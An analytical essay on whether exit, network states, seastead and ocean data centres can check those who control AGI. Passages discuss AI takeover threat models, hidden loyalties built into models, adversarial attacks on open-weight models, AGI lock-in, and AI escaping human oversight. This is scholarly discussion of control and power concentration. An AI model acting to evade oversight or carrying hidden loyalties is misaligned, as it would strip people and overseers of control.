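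Srinivasan says that money alone should not buy membership, and that applicants must also show that they share the community's values. This requirement doesn't help anyone who lacks the money. He gave a better answer in his 2013 talk, when he pointed out that America was built by emigrants, including people who had fled pogroms, Nazism and communism. Exit has mattered most to people in danger, many of them poor. But they needed a country that would take them in, and a network state would choose its members.

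Buterin has a different answer to the charge that zones are havens for billionaires. He would rather see a rich man try out his ideas in a remote place, where others join only by choice, than impose them on a whole country. In his experience, people who start working on new communities become less interested in taking over governments. That may be true of the people he knows, but Thiel funded seasteading and later the campaigns of American politicians.

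### Many AIs instead of one

Srinivasan expects AI, too, to develop in many separate communities. In *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded in December 2023, he argues that people who fear a single all-powerful AI are picturing the vengeful God of the Bible. In his own polytheistic model, there are many AIs, like the Greek or Hindu gods, and each is tied to a different culture and held in check by the others. He expects at least an American and a Chinese AI, then an Indian one, and eventually one for every civilisation able to raise the money.

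He also argues that no AI could simply take over. Small errors grow so fast in chaotic systems that even a superintelligence could not predict them far ahead. It could not forge a digital signature without the secret key. It would need people, who have their own interests, to mine ore and run its data centres. An AI that tried to direct a thousand humans would have to give each of them a reason to obey. He adds that drones are different because they do whatever their controller tells them. The host, Nathan Labenz, was less reassured and saw at least a significant chance that AIs would become independent of humans.

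Srinivasan was arguing about an AI that turns against people, and his remark about drones is much less comforting if a person controls them. Hadshar fears that a ruler could replace soldiers, who might refuse orders, with machines that cannot. In *The Network State*, Srinivasan expects robots to take over more and more police work, with officers giving orders from a keyboard. A balance between AIs would not help someone who lives under one of them. He notes that China built its own versions of American technology to make sure its government had ultimate control. That protects the Chinese government from American companies, but it does not protect Chinese citizens from their government.

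The AIs would also have to be roughly equal in strength for the balance to hold. Small communities cannot train a leading model, so they would rely on open-weight ones. The best of these are good enough for much ordinary work, but they trail the leading closed models by some months. That gap could matter a lot against a rival that has the best closed models.

Running a downloaded model is much easier than training a new one. By a common rule of thumb, a model with *N* active parameters needs about 2*N* arithmetic operations to produce one token (a word or piece of a word) and about 6*N* operations for each token it is trained on. Training it on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about as much computing as producing 60 trillion. A community of 10,000 people who each used 100,000 tokens a day would need more than 160 years to use that many.

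A network state could download and run a good model, and adapt it to its own values fairly cheaply. Nobody could take its copy away. But it would depend on large companies, or the governments behind them, to keep releasing better models, and on other people's chips. Srinivasan's AI gods would then mostly be variants of a few models from the United States and China.

Open weights have another drawback for a small community. Srinivasan suggested that anyone who has a model's weights can find inputs that make it fail, and Labenz agreed that no known design reliably resists such attacks. Srinivasan found this reassuring, because he thought it meant people could always defeat a dangerous AI. But a powerful state could use the same method against a community that relied on an open model, while keeping the weights of its own model secret.

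### Spreading the technology

Buterin discussed the same imbalance in another December 2025 essay, *Balance of Power*. He preferred the Silicon Valley of 2013, when people there talked about leaving, to that of 2025, when technology companies had allied with the American government. He argued that companies and the state can check each other, but not if they work together against everyone else.

Buterin's remedy is to spread technology more widely so that its makers do not keep all the control. Governments could require companies to share more of what they know, and outsiders could build products that work with a dominant company's service without its permission. For AI, this would shorten the lead that worries Carvalho. It would also put dangerous abilities in more hands, so Buterin wants to develop defences at the same time, such as more secure software and better protection against pandemics.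 Unlike a network state, this plan would help people who stay where they are. But the companies with the largest lead have the least reason to share what they know, so the plan depends largely on persuading governments to require it.

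## Whether people can leave the reach of those who control AGI

In June 2025 Peter Thiel told New York Times columnist Ross Douthat a story about Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis said he was working on the most important project in the world, a superhuman AI. Musk said the same of his plan to settle other planets. Hassabis replied that his AI would be able to follow Musk to Mars, and Musk went quiet. *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025) quotes Thiel's account at length. According to Thiel, Musk didn't absorb the point until 2024. Thiel, who in 2009 had named outer space as a place to escape from politics, said that if Earth's AI and governments will both follow the colonists, "maybe you have to do something other than just going to Mars."

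Vanity Fair had already published the exchange in *Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse* (2017). In that version, Musk brought up AI himself, saying he wanted Mars as a "bolt-hole" in case AI turned on humanity. Hassabis, amused, said that AI would simply follow, but Musk maintained that in some scenarios it wouldn't. Taylor's *Elon Musk Takes On AI* reproduces the opening of this version. In Isaacson's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), Musk worries about war and asteroids until Hassabis tells him to add AI to the list. Musk then falls silent for almost a minute and soon invests $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on it.

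So Musk had heard the objection long before 2024. Thiel may still be right that Musk took years to fully grasp it, because in March 2023 Musk told Isaacson that getting to Mars was now "far more pressing". But Musk never relied on distance alone. In the same conversation he said he was starting an AI company, and years earlier he had co-founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

Hassabis was joking about an AI, but his reply applies equally to a person or government that controls one. Moving far away protects people only if those in power cannot reach them there. Software can be sent by radio, and a signal takes at most about 22 minutes to get to Mars, so an AI could arrive months before a spaceship if the colony had computers able to run it.

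A sufficiently powerful ruler might also stop the colonists from leaving. According to *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), an institution with overwhelming military and economic power, staffed by loyal AGI systems, would have to keep others from acquiring very destructive weapons if it was to last. It might also have to prevent unauthorised space travel, because people who got away could build a civilisation strong enough to threaten it.

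### When a ruler does not need the people who leave

Most emigrants on Earth would pose no such threat, and a ruler with AGI might not care whether they left. Exit restrains a ruler only if people have somewhere to go and their departure harms the ruler, and AGI could make both less likely.

Hadshar fears that governments living off AI would neglect their citizens, as some oil-rich governments do. This fear is part of an argument known as gradual disempowerment. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI by the token, restates the argument, and the essay series *Intelligence Curse* gives figures for the comparison with oil. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied an average of only 11.5 percent of government revenue in OECD countries, most of which are rich. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's, and *Intelligence Curse* predicts that AI will push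 other governments towards figures like these.

A government loses less revenue when residents leave if most of its revenue comes from AI companies. Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue, 80 of them from its residents' work. If a tenth of the residents leave, and they earn about as much as everyone else, the government loses 8 units. If AI companies instead supply 80 units and residents' work only 20, the same departure costs the government 2 units, and 40 percent of the residents would have to leave before it lost 8. If it had been spending 3 units on schools and hospitals for the tenth who left, their departure would leave it 1 unit better off.

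Revenue alone does not determine how a government treats people, though. *Position* says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but *Intelligence Curse* cites Oman as an example of the opposite. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom the essays quote, attribute such differences to how threatened the rulers feel. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* also doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial, since pensioners in democracies pay little tax on wages but still get a great deal of attention from politicians.

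The argument is therefore much stronger if AI does the policing as well as the work. Borretti makes this case in *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*. He suggests that a group has a say in politics if it can coordinate and can also either fight or withhold work that others need:

Power ⇔ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

Here ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too scattered and illiterate to act together. Modern workers can act together, and a truckers' strike can halt a country. Borretti fears that AGI would remove every term on the right. Drones would outfight people with rifles, AI would do the vital work, and AI could constantly watch each person for signs of organising. People might still have jobs, such as teaching fitness classes or brewing craft beer, but strikes in those jobs would not worry a government.

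Exit has one advantage over a strike: people can leave one at a time without coordinating. East Germans could hurt their government this way for years before they could safely march. But their departure hurt because the state needed their work. Surveillance alone would leave people some power to hurt a government by leaving, but automating their work would remove that power even without surveillance.

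Borretti is not sure of his own argument. He thinks it would most likely fail through inertia, with everyone in power preferring to keep the existing system going. He also considers the objection that countries have not become more authoritarian as their workers moved from factories into services. He replies that a few dockers and drivers can still paralyse a service economy, and that office workers benefit from the leverage these workers have. He dislikes this reply because it is hard to falsify, since a country could look safe until AI replaced the last drivers.

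The other condition, having somewhere to go, gets less attention. A footnote in *Intelligence Curse* points out that countries admit immigrants mainly for the economic benefits of their work. If that work had no value, other countries would have little reason to let people in, just as their own government had little reason to keep them. Refugees would then depend on the host country's goodwill or on laws that earlier generations had passed.

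### People whose departure would still hurt

Some people would keep their leverage. In the invented example, if one AI company paid 30 of the 100 units, its departure would cost the government fifteen times as much as losing a tenth of the residents. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power could pass to a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials. According to the paper, there is little reason to think these people would lose power too, unless the AI systems pursued aims that nobody had given them.

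An AI company could copy its trained models abroad in hours, since they are just files, but its data centres are much harder to move. They are fixed in place and need enormous amounts of electricity, and a government can seize them or cut their power. Data centres are therefore more like land, which kings could always tax, than like Montesquieu's bills of exchange. This makes an AI company's threat to leave weaker than its share of revenue suggests, unless it already has computing power in several countries.

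People with scarce skills can leave more easily. *Intelligence Curse* gives the example of Silicon Valley's engineers, whose employers bought them pool tables and did their laundry to stop them from moving to a rival. The essays add that AI's progress in programming has begun to weaken the engineers' bargaining position. The researchers who build AI may keep their leverage longest. While a company needs them, they could refuse to build hidden loyalties into its models and resign if the company insisted. That might protect everyone else, provided the researchers were willing to do so and rivals did not hire them to build hidden loyalties into their own models.

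Owners of capital are more likely to bargain for themselves than for ordinary residents. A company that could withdraw 30 units might obtain lower taxes or a say in policy, but residents would gain only if their interests coincided with the company's. If the company were the concentrated power, its ability to leave would give people another reason to fear it.

### Rival states as a check on tyranny

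The better case for exit is that a tyranny is harder to sustain when some of the world lies outside it. The economist Bryan Caplan outlined this argument on Econlib (2005) in a preview of his essay "The Totalitarian Threat". Totalitarian regimes have not lasted long. Hitler's fell to foreign armies, while the Soviet Union and China relaxed after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan concluded that such a regime needs loyal successors to last. It could raise them in isolation, but it would then fall behind freer rivals. If it stays open enough to keep up, its future leaders learn that people elsewhere live better, and lose faith.

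Caplan therefore feared world government most, since it would leave no rivals. On Econlib in 2008, he put the probability at 5 percent that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last a thousand or more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that a truly perpetual regime is much less likely than that, and that some increases in global cooperation are worth the risk because they could help prevent catastrophes such as engineered pandemics. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet".

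AGI would make outsiders more important as a check on those in power. Finnveden and his colleagues argue that AGI-based institutions could pursue almost any goal until "an external source stops them". AGI systems would not grow old, and backup copies could survive an assassination, so the succession problem would disappear. Loyal AI soldiers would not join a coup. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, so succession may matter less than Caplan thought. But if AGI also prevented rebellion, foreign powers would be almost the only check left.

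Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lasting control is feasible, assuming that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up. Surveillance would not then be a serious obstacle. In 2022 a customer could rent eight AI chips, with roughly the computing power of a human brain, for about $10 an hour. Using them to watch one person around the clock would cost $87,600 a year. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so after ten years the annual cost would be between about $290 and $14,600.

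This is a good reason to keep many countries independent, but a weaker one for founding small communities. The free rivals Caplan describes were rich and heavily armed, and a seastead with a few hundred residents would not make a dictatorship fall behind. It could still offer a glimpse of a better life, as West Berlin did for East Germans, but West Berlin survived because American, British and French troops were stationed there.

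Having many governments also does not guarantee independence if they all rely on the same AI. Countries that depended on the few American and Chinese firms in Carvalho's scenario might remain legally sovereign and keep their armies but be unable to shelter anyone whom those firms, or the governments behind them, wanted back.

### Hammond's archipelago

In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond imagines AI weakening governments. His scenario assumes that the United States hardly reforms itself. In the early 2030s, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, tax revenue falls, and regulators can monitor only a small part of the economy. People turn to private arbitration, schools and security, much as passengers in New York once left regulated taxis for apps. After 2040, cities reincorporate as company towns, and America would be a failed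 state without its "archipelago of micro-jurisdictions". This is close to the world that Friedman and Srinivasan want, and nobody has to win a government's consent to create it.

It is too early to test the later stages, but some of Hammond's assumptions can be checked. He expected energy and capital to limit AI by about 2030, with companies unable to build data centres fast enough. A shortage of electrical capacity had already slowed construction in the United States by 2026. He also expected powerful AI to spread widely, and it has done so through open-weight models, though with a delay. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the partners that first got Anthropic's Mythos model, and were to use the head start to prepare defences. Large organisations thus got the new hacking abilities, and time to protect themselves, before small communities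 did.

Hammond's scenario also assumes that the biggest models turn out to be "eminently controllable", which looks more doubtful. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a mechanism for monitoring and enforcing an optional pause in AI development, in response to the danger that AI might rewrite its own code beyond human oversight.

The case for exit depends most on governments failing to adapt. So far they have easily closed small experiments, as Malaysia did with the Network School. The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* argues that cheap weapons such as small drones could let rebels and warlords break up weak states. Its evidence includes two attacks in June 2025, in which Ukraine and Israel smuggled drones deep into enemy territory and, with the help of AI, destroyed bombers and radar systems. But it predicts that Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia will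 respond with harder borders and AI surveillance of civilians. If that is right, exit would become easier mainly where nobody controls much AI, and harder in the countries that lead in it.

Hammond does not present the archipelago as a refuge. In his story, fragmentation gives ordinary people more places to live but removes the only institutions able to restrain the most powerful group. Cars must pass through checkpoints to enter the company towns, and few people without private security venture outside. Abroad, strong states use AI to conquer failed neighbours. One of the free cities, in Solano County, California, belongs to AI engineers and trillionaires who are about to switch on a superintelligence, and no government is left that could stop them.

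### Computing power of one's own

A breakaway community would depend less on such a group if it owned its own computers. HavenCo tried something like this with ordinary servers in 2000. To stay beyond the reach of large governments, it set up on Sealand, a wartime sea fort about 12 kilometres off the English coast that the Bates family had declared an independent principality in 1967. It offered to host almost anything but attracted few customers, most of them gambling sites. Britain had extended its territorial sea past the fort in 1987 but left the company alone. HavenCo still depended on the Bates family, however, and they took control after a quarrel in 2002. Ryan Lackey, one of the founders, left, and HavenCo went offline in 2008.

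An AI version would need hardware that is much more specialised, but perhaps not very much of it for everyday use. If a community of 10,000 people each used 100,000 tokens a day, running an open-weight model with 50 billion active parameters would take about 10²⁰ operations a day, or a little over 10¹⁵ a second. The eight chips that Finnveden and his colleagues priced could do this in theory, but the community would need several times as many because demand has peaks and chips seldom run at full speed. AI agents working on long tasks would also use far more tokens, but a town could still afford the hardware.

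Buying the chips depends on politics as well as money. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped how much computing power most countries could import. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. The rule exempted small orders, so a town might still have got its chips, but a community large enough to train a leading model, or to defend itself against a state that had one, would have needed the US government's permission.

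Panthalassa, an American start-up, wants to solve the problem of power supply by running AI servers at sea on energy from waves. In May 2026 it announced a $140 million funding round led by Thiel, which reportedly valued it at close to $1 billion. *Peter Thiel is leading investment in an ocean data center* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes each of the company's floating "nodes" as a sphere on top of a steel structure that reaches nearly 280 feet below the surface. As the sphere bobs on the waves, water moves up and down inside the structure and spins turbines. The turbines power a sealed AI server, which the sea cools. The company had been developing prototypes since 2021 and planned to put its third design, Ocean-3, in the northern Pacific during 2026 and begin commercial use in 2027.

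Parts of the idea have been tested. Microsoft sank 864 servers off Scotland in 2018, and over two years they failed at about an eighth of the rate of comparable machines on land, though Microsoft ended the project in 2024. But a lone machine at sea is vulnerable to attack. Md Jahidul Islam, an engineer at the University of Florida, has warned that attackers could target undersea servers with sound, which carries well in water. Panthalassa told Rogelberg that this was "a non-issue" because its electronics have no moving parts. Even if that is true, a navy could tow the node away, as Thailand's navy did with a seastead.

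A government could still control a node that makes its own power through the company that owns it. Elizabeth Nolan Brown pointed out in Reason in September 2026 that even data centres beyond national waters would belong to companies based in some country and subject to its oversight. Undersea centres would also need cables to land, and a floating node would need some other link to its customers, such as a satellite. The American government could give orders to Panthalassa's managers without sending a ship. The same weakness limits Luckey's SLAB as a refuge, however far it is from shore.

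*The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025) treats seasteading and Mars as ways for very rich men to secede from everyone else. This is only half right about Thiel, because he has also spent heavily on American politicians and his ocean venture, Panthalassa, doesn't claim autonomy. It presents its nodes as a new source of energy for AI. Still, Heer is right to ask who benefits. Moving servers from Virginia to the Pacific changes who supplies the electricity, but the same kind of investors own the chips and decide who may use them.

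Offshore computing would spread power if the people who relied on it also controlled it, for instance if a town owned a few nodes and ran open-weight models on them. A supplier could not then cut the town off at will. But Panthalassa's chief executive talks about building factories and deploying fleets, which suggests that the company will run the nodes itself. If its fleets succeed, they will add to the computing power of companies that can already afford the most.
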